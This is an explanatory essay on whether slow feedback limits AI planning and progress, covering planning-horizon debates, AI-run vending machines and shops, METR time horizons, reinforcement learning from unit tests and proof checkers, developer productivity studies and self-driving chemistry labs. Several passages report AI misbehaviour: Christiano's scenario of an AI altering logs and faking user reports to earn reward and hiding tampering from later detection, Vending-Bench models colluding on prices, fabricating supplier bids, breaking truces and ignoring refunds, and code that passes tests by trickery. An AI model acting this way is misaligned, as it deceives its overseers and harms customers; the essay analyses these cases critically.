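Without feedback, a plan ten times as long can have 110 times the error. Choosing between plans can double that error. With 100-step plans, the model may overrate the plan it picks by 49.5 points and underrate the best one by as much. The chosen plan could therefore score 99 points below the best one, out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is nearly useless at that length.

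This is a worst case, in which a single wrong prediction spoils everything after it. Most mistakes do less damage. If a shopkeeper misjudges Monday's soft-drink sales by two cans, the error will hardly matter by Friday. But the last column overstates how much feedback helps, because it covers only the accuracy of predictions. A planner that looks just ten steps ahead will make accurate forecasts and still ignore an investment that pays off at step 50.

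Barak and Edelman raise a separate problem about learning to make long plans. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time but a 100-step task only 0.6 per cent of the time, so it will rarely see a success to learn from. A company can't go back to last spring and try another strategy, the way AlphaZero could go back to an earlier chess position and try another move.

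They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives, and they doubt that learning on the job would make up for this. They estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (pieces of words) a year, while training an AI might use a trillion. At that rate, a worker would need half a million years to take in as much, although they put the figure at five million in their essay.

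### Is the economy like the weather?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The standard results concern systems that stay within a fixed range of states, as weather roughly does. A forecast for a day many years ahead can therefore only give the usual range for the season. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries, and humanity is far from any physical limit on them. Kosoy concluded that an AI good at acquiring resources and inventing things would have plenty of room to out-plan people.

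Barak answered that one can split the future into a predictable trend and a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. He argued that a fairly simple rule captures the trend and does better over long periods, because complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise. Kosoy was unconvinced without a more rigorous version of the argument. She replied that the world contains fast and slow processes that influence one another, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do now. For example, a government planning a port could choose the harbour for the next fifty years, then the construction work for this year, without forecasting the trade in any particular month.

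Barak's answer is persuasive about forecasting, since it's hard to beat a simple trend when predicting economic growth ten years ahead. But a planner needs to know what difference its own actions would make, which the trend doesn't show. A chess grandmaster can't predict a beginner's moves but can be nearly certain of winning, because she sees the whole board after every move and can respond. Skill and feedback together can make a distant outcome predictable even when the path to it isn't. The remaining disagreement is about how often real strategies resemble a chess game, where the player sees everything relevant at once, rather than selling at a loss and waiting.

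Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, worried about what systems trained on quick feedback might come to pursue, an objection that would apply even if AI were no better than people at long-range planning. He imagined a company that trains an AI to write software by rewarding it when the software appears to work well. The AI might learn to earn the reward by hiding problems, for instance by altering logs or faking user reports. When the company discovered this weeks later, it would train the AI not to do it. The AI might then stop tampering altogether, or it might learn to care about results over a longer period and tamper only where nobody would find out later. Christiano guessed there was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

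Edelman thought this required businesses to ignore a danger they had good reason to care about. A company whose AI deceives it suffers much of the harm, as it would with a dishonest employee. That may be a good reason to expect companies to look for tampering, but they may still be unable to tell an honest system from one that has become better at hiding its tampering.

### AI systems that run a business

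Running a shop requires many small decisions whose results arrive within days and a few large ones whose results take months. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has had them run shops in simulation and in real premises.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the simulation, in which a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

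In the newest results, from summer 2026, three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 because the machines were competing. The models also began coordinating their prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

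TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds while achieving a record score. Andon Labs has instructed models in this benchmark to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance after a year, so some ruthlessness is unsurprising. But that balance is also a proxy measure. A real shop that refused refunds might later face bad reviews or lawsuits, while nothing after the last simulated day affects the benchmark score. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had already described another Claude model that misbehaved and made excuses for it.

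More reasoning doesn't always help in these tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on the "High" reasoning setting than on "Max". On Max, it produced about five times as much reasoning text. This filled its working memory, so it had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it forgot more as a result. If so, the extra reasoning made the model worse at using feedback it had already received.

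The real shops have had more basic problems. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People stocked the fridge, while Claudius chose the products, set the prices and messaged with customers. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up.

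Many of these mistakes had nothing to do with long-range planning, and some continued after feedback arrived. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase, with loss-making weeks largely gone by December, after it had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added software that always displayed what each item had cost. It also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which it counts among the most effective changes. A second AI, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it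 was added, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. The staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for bargains, though those who kept trying still found weaknesses. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals.

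Real customers differ from simulated ones mainly in how inventive they are. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried an AI-run kiosk in its newsroom, the system spent its money on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Futurism contrasts this with the later success of Claude Opus 4.6 in the simulation. The kiosk used older models, so the contrast doesn't show how much harder real customers are than simulated ones, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) attributes the kiosk's bankruptcy to reporters who talked it into giving away its stock. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, but not a group of reporters with time to manipulate the system.

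Andon Labs' most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 with an AI manager called Luna and human staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says that the company gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The lease alone commits Andon Labs to $270,000, regardless of the shop's results in its first month.

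Accounts of the early finances conflict. A founder told the television reporter Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, that the shop was making a profit. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says the shop had lost about $13,000 and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent accounts for half of that daily amount. The loss is more plausible, since a new shop has to pay for stock and decoration before it sells much.

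Luna also made a long-range forecast. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot relayed an SFGate reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Luna's forecast was probably wrong, though confirming that would require the shop's financial records. We also can't tell from one shop whether the products, the location or the management was to blame.

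Luna's everyday management has been patchy too. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs has also put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the first two weeks enthusiastically, but two weeks is too short to show whether the café is a good business or a novelty.

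These trials are poor tests of Barak and Edelman's argument. Sales figures arrived every day, and most of the recorded failures came from forgetting them, failing to check a fact or giving in to a customer. Better memory and stricter procedures can prevent many of these failures without any improvement in long-range prediction. An AI would need to run a shop competently day to day before anyone could test whether its three-year strategy was better than a person's.

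### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long AI systems can work, the time horizon, is easily confused with a planning horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

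This doesn't mean the model can predict events 16 hours ahead. It may finish such a task much faster than a person would, and it gets feedback throughout. A model writing software can run its code, read the error message and try again hundreds of times, so it may only ever need to predict the result of its next few changes. A simulated year on Vending-Bench is similar, because the model sees its sales as the year goes on.

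A decision can also take little work but require a long forecast. Signing a three-year lease takes an afternoon, but whether it was wise depends on how the business does over those three years. To measure how far ahead a system can plan without feedback, researchers would have to withhold the results of its actions for longer and longer periods and record how quickly its performance fell.

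## What happens where a computer can check the result?

In software and mathematics, a computer can often check an attempt within seconds. If slow feedback is what holds AI back, AI should improve fastest in these fields, and it has improved very fast in both. But the quick checks cover only part of the work, and the people who do the rest haven't sped up nearly as much.

### From an attempt to a reward

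A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on an example and compares the output with the right answer. To test a function that finds the median of a list, a programmer might give it 3, 1 and 2 and check that it returns 2. Companies use such tests to train language models by reinforcement learning. One common version works like this:

1. The model receives a programming problem and writes several solutions, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
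2. A computer runs each solution against the tests, in a sealed-off environment where faulty code can't do any damage.
3. A solution that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other solution earns 0.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. It then adjusts the model to make the solutions with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

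If two of eight solutions pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To learn to solve hard problems, the model therefore needs to make enough attempts that some succeed.

A model that succeeds with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one success in n attempts. In Barak and Edelman's example of a 100-step task, p was 0.6 per cent. The chance of at least one success would then be about 5 per cent in eight attempts and 95 per cent in 500. If a test takes five seconds, one computer can check 500 programs in 42 minutes, and a company can use thousands of computers at once.

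Programs such as Lean can check mathematical proofs. The model writes its proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker either accepts the whole proof, which earns the reward, or reports an error. For problems with a definite answer, such as a number, a computer can compare the model's answer with the correct one.

A function that always returns 2 would pass the median test above, and a model may learn tricks like this if they earn the reward. Programmers can add more tests, but they can't test every possible input. A proof covers every case, so a proof that the checker accepts is much stronger evidence. Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker can't.

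### How much of the progress in mathematics is due to feedback?

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The QbitAI article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

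Automatic checking can explain only part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, doesn't need a checker. To separate the contributions, researchers would have to train similar models with one of the three left out, which would be extremely expensive at this scale.

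Tools may also have helped. Epoch AI let GPT-5 Pro search the web and run code during the test, so the model could test a guess before answering. This gave it feedback while it was solving the problem, rather than during training. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Repeated attempts therefore help even without further training, as long as something can pick out the correct answers.

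In June 2026 Epoch AI also published a corrected version of the test, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so the corrections may have raised scores. The corrections can't explain the rise from 13 to 38 per cent, because both scores were on the earlier set of 48 problems.

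Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had seen many of the problems. It has the problems and solutions for 28 of those 48. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25 per cent of these, compared with 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. If the model had memorised answers, it would have done better on the problems OpenAI has, although the difference is small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro's score was genuine, and some reassurance about Astra's.

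A mathematics problem, like a game of chess, contains or implies everything needed to solve it, so FrontierMath can't show how well the same amount of practice would work in a field where some of the facts are missing.

### Waiting for reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program. Colleagues usually review the changes before merging them into the main version.

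*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

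Some of the increase might have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used them more.

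The later gain is harder to interpret, because productive developers may simply use AI more. The researchers also tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet. These gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that such methods underestimate a benefit that grows over time. AI probably raised output at this company, but the exact size of the increase is unknown.

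Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. An AI system reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging than comparable ones.

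An AI reviewer responds quickly, but unlike a unit test, it gives an opinion. The company had partly replaced a slow measure of quality with a faster, less certain one. This did no obvious harm, since developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes or make more follow-up fixes. But those figures wouldn't reveal a security flaw that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

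In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that automated AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is useful, but the rest would still have reached users.

The company that He and colleagues studied was unusually favourable to AI. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The effect on review is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers publicly available AI projects, where people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysts weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from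 a few prolific contributors.

### Waiting for users

A merged change still has to become a product that somebody wants. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, matched each new user of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

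Commits, which are saved bundles of changes, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code as the developer types. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by 30 per cent.

The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software. A fairer comparison is between 140 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases, which is still a large gap.

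Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks at the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that each is a poor substitute for the other. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the formula for trading thinking against experiments. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at that stage by only 26 per cent.

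The researchers also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number has grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

Unit tests can't predict this because they check whether an app works, not whether anyone wants it. But poor feedback may not be the cause. Demirer and colleagues say that the extra apps may be low quality, or that users may need more time to find them, and they can't tell which from their data. They also had no data on software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where AI may have been more useful. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy project, and matching developers on past activity can't fully correct for that.

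### When the experiment is a training run

AI companies also use AI to improve AI. To test a new training method, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of its products.

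Anthropic has a small test of this kind of research. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

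AI progress as a whole has sped up much less. Anthropic says the length of task AI models can complete now doubles about every four months, rather than every seven as before. That is about 1.75 times the earlier pace, and larger computing budgets may explain part of the increase. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had increased their output about fourfold, but Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower.

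One reason for the difference is that the coding test has a clear goal and results that can be measured quickly, whereas training a leading model takes far longer. Another is that the original code evidently left plenty of room for improvement, since a person could make it four times faster in a day. Code that engineers have spent years optimising probably can't be sped up as much.

Results from small experiments may also fail to carry over to large models. In another Anthropic project, AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the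 result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This resembles the simulation gap in robotics, with the small model in place of the simulator.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

If AI systems could do the work of a million researchers, they would need computing power both to run and to do their experiments. Economists disagree about how much good researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

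Better researchers can choose more promising experiments and stop failing ones early. They can also write faster code, which lets the same chips run more experiments. But these gains have limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Better training methods may also depend on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that past improvements have helped large models more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. They also offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers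 may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more computing power every year, and might have found different methods if computing power had stayed fixed.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use price data to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute it for researchers will spend a larger share of its budget on computing, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will spend a smaller share. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

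Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a useful experiment always needs 1 per cent of the largest model's computing power, a company that acquires ten times as many chips and builds a model ten times as large can't run any more experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

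### Could AI progress sustain itself?

Better AI can find better training methods, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this cycle is strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better methods on capability > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better methods on capability at 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

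To estimate the real figure, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI helped programmers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they think the gain per point is rising.

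The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research resources still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research depends on computing power as well as staff. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities AI companies should measure than for deciding whether the threshold is close.

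Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all kinds of work. An AI that is good at these tasks might still be poor at work it has had little chance to practise, as Reed would expect. But they also suggest that it might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, so that AI would need less feedback in fields where feedback is slow.

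## How far does physical testing hold AI back in materials and chemistry?

A chemist has to make a new substance before testing it, while a programmer can test new code within seconds. Self-driving laboratories can work day and night, and their software usually finds a good material in several times fewer experiments than random testing. How long each experiment takes depends mainly on what the researchers want to know. An instrument can measure a crystal's brightness in minutes, but finding out whether it will still be bright in five years takes far longer. An automated laboratory can also misread its own results, which is the subject of the field's best-known dispute.

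### Choosing the next experiment

A self-driving laboratory typically starts by making and measuring a few recipes spread across the range of possibilities. It then usually applies Bayesian optimisation, the method Claude was compared with in the dye experiment. This method uses a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. For each untried recipe, the model predicts a result μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near recipes already tested and large elsewhere.

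The software now has to choose between recipes that will probably be good and recipes it knows little about. A common rule, expected improvement, scores each recipe by how far it should beat the best result so far, f*, on average. Any result below f* counts as zero improvement. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the score is

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z.

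Suppose a laboratory is looking for the brightest crystal, and its best so far scores 70. A model predicts that recipe A will score about 72, with fairly little uncertainty, and that recipe B will score 66, with much more uncertainty.

| Recipe | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 70 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 84% | 2.2 |
| B | 66 | 12 | 37% | 3.1 |
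| B, after testing it | 62.4 | 3.8 | 2% | 0.03 |

B ranks higher under the rule because, although it will probably fail, it could produce a large gain, while A is likely to produce a small one.

The machines make B and measure a score of 62. The model combines this measurement with its earlier prediction of 66, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. If the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 4, the new prediction is 66 + (144/160) × (62 − 66) = 62.4, where 144 is the square of the earlier prediction's standard deviation of 12, and 160 is 144 plus the square of the instrument's error. B is now hardly worth repeating. The model also lowers its predictions for recipes similar to B, so one bad result can keep the laboratory from making several other poor recipes. Unless A is one of those similar recipes, the laboratory makes A next.

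The choice depends on the model estimating its uncertainty accurately. If it had given B a standard deviation of 4 instead of 12, B's expected improvement would have been only 0.3, and the laboratory would have stayed with recipes it already understood. The rule also considers only the next experiment, so it ignores how a result might inform later choices.

### How many experiments does the software save?

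Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed 42 studies that compared such algorithms with another way of choosing experiments. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the other method needs ÷ experiments the algorithm needs

The acceleration factor compares how many experiments random testing and an algorithm need to reach the same result. If random testing needs 60 experiments to find a crystal that scores 80 and the algorithm needs 10, the factor is 6. Adesiji and colleagues also found a median of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher for recipes with more adjustable quantities, where random testing wastes more attempts.

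A sixfold reduction in experiments is usually measured against random testing, but chemists don't pick recipes at random. In one simulated search for the best temperature for a synthesis, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10, which is where the factor of 1.3 comes from. A harder test, with ten adjustable quantities, compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The chemists' prior knowledge helped most early on, when there were few results to learn from.

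Some of the highest acceleration factors are also less impressive than they look. Researchers developing light-emitting quantum dots ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the possibilities, then let an algorithm choose the next ones. After four more rounds, it had beaten the best of the 150. The reported factor of 37.5 appears to be 150 divided by 4, but the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments. In another project, on the toughness of printed structures, the factor was 18 or 56 depending on which result the two methods being compared had to match.

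Most of the evidence doesn't come from new experiments either. Adesiji and colleagues class only seven of the 33 factors in their table as experimental. Nineteen come from replaying old data, where the algorithm can choose only among recipes already made, and seven come from computer models. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search, although the researchers built the simulation from real measurements.

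Most importantly, the acceleration factor compares the number of experiments, not the time they take. A robot could prepare all 60 random recipes on one plate and measure them in a single round. The algorithm's ten experiments take ten rounds if it waits for each result before choosing the next. If a round lasts a day, random testing finishes nine days sooner, though it uses six times as much material. Many laboratories compromise by having the software choose a batch at a time, but it then chooses most of each batch with fewer results than it would have if it chose one experiment at a time.

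The second measure, the enhancement factor, compares the two methods after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = algorithm's best result so far ÷ other method's best result so far

If the best crystal after 40 experiments scores 90 with the algorithm and 75 with random testing, the enhancement factor is 90/75, or 1.2. In the studies Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, this factor rose to a peak at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable quantity, then fell. For a recipe with four such quantities, the peak would come after about 40 to 80 experiments.

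The factor starts near 1 because the algorithm has no results to learn from and chooses little better than chance. Once it has enough results to estimate how each quantity affects the outcome, it concentrates on the promising recipes and pulls ahead of random testing. Later it gets close to the best possible material and can improve little, while random testing goes on improving. After n random experiments, the typical best result is at the percentile 0.5^(1/n) of all possible results. One experiment gives the 50th percentile, ten give the 93rd, and a hundred give the 99.3rd. The order of testing makes little difference if a laboratory is going to test nearly every recipe.

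The figure of 10 to 20 applies to the materials that researchers have studied so far, and other materials could differ. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the algorithm needed more experiments when good recipes occupied a smaller part of the range, and still more when the measurements were noisy. The size of the peak also depends on the material. If the best possible crystal is only 1.3 times as bright as the median one, no algorithm can achieve an enhancement factor above 1.3.

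Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments further. In the study on printed structures, the algorithm needed a tenth as many real tests when it started with results from mechanical simulations. This supports the view that calculation can replace many experiments, at least where the mechanics are well understood.

### What an instrument can measure in twelve hours

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, shows how short the delay can get. It makes nanoplatelets, light-emitting crystal sheets a few billionths of a metre thick. The researchers wanted bright ones without lead or other toxic heavy metals. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the laboratory mixes each recipe in a tiny droplet that flows through a tube, where instruments analyse it automatically. Software then uses the measurement to adjust the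 ingredients, temperature or reaction time for the next droplet.

PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found what the university calls the best nanoplatelets of their kind. Small droplets help because they heat up quickly and use little material. The speed also depends on the choice of goal, since an instrument can shine light on a droplet and measure its glow almost immediately.

Durability is slower to test because the damage itself takes time. A solar panel may have to last 25 years outdoors. Testing a battery for 1,000 cycles, at two hours per cycle, takes 83 days of continuous running. Measurements on a droplet also can't show whether a factory will be able to make the material by the tonne, or whether the material will harm people who work with it for years.

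Engineers speed up durability tests by heating the sample, since most chemical damage happens faster when it's hot. A standard formula for how much faster is

speed-up = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy barrier that the damaging reaction has to overcome. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a sample at 85°C ages about 96 times as fast as one at 25°C, so 38 days in the oven stand for ten years of use. But if the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the speed-up is only 26, and the same 38 days stand for less than three years. Heat can also cause damage that would never happen at room temperature. An oven test is therefore a proxy measure, and checking it requires some samples that have aged at normal speed.

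A fast search still helps because the researchers can start the slow tests sooner and with better candidates. They can also age many samples side by side. But once the search takes 12 hours, making it ten times faster saves less than half a day on a project that includes months of ageing.

### A month of chemistry planned by AI

In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one, a Polish company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, asked AI to both choose and carry out a research project. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for planning and analysing chemical experiments. The fullest account is IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese article drawing on the company's interview with TechCrunch.

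The researchers gave the system a few general instructions to look for valuable new reagents that would make a new kind of reaction possible, with every step happening in one container to keep costs down. The system started on 2 October and had an idea and a detailed plan within three days. It proposed joining two common molecular building blocks with a carbon-carbon bond, which involved removing a nitrogen atom from the molecule. Many drugs contain structures of this kind, and chemists often need several separate operations to make them.

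On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each testing two starting compounds. Human chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots began two days later. Maria's models finished analysing the results six days after that. Some intermediate products looked promising, but the nitrogen hadn't come out as planned.

The chemists examined the products and traced the problem to two ingredients that reacted badly with each other and were used in nearly all 384 experiments. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed this incompatibility beforehand. Luckily, one experiment in the plan didn't combine the two ingredients, and it worked.

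The chemists ran some checks and asked the system to plan another round that replaced the problem ingredient and changed some other conditions. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the laboratory tried seven reactions entirely in one container, and six gave the intended product. By 1 November, the researchers had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* gives the same figures.

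The improvement from almost nothing to 37 in 96 is good evidence that the chemists had found the fault, although the system changed other conditions at the same time. The rise to six in seven is weaker evidence of further learning, because seven is a small sample and the last round tested something different.

Running 384 reactions in parallel made the mistake more wasteful, because the laboratory repeated the same error hundreds of times before anyone saw a result. A trial of ten reactions would probably have revealed the problem, but it would have added another round of experiments. The variety in the plan was more useful than its size, since a single unusual experiment showed that the idea could work.

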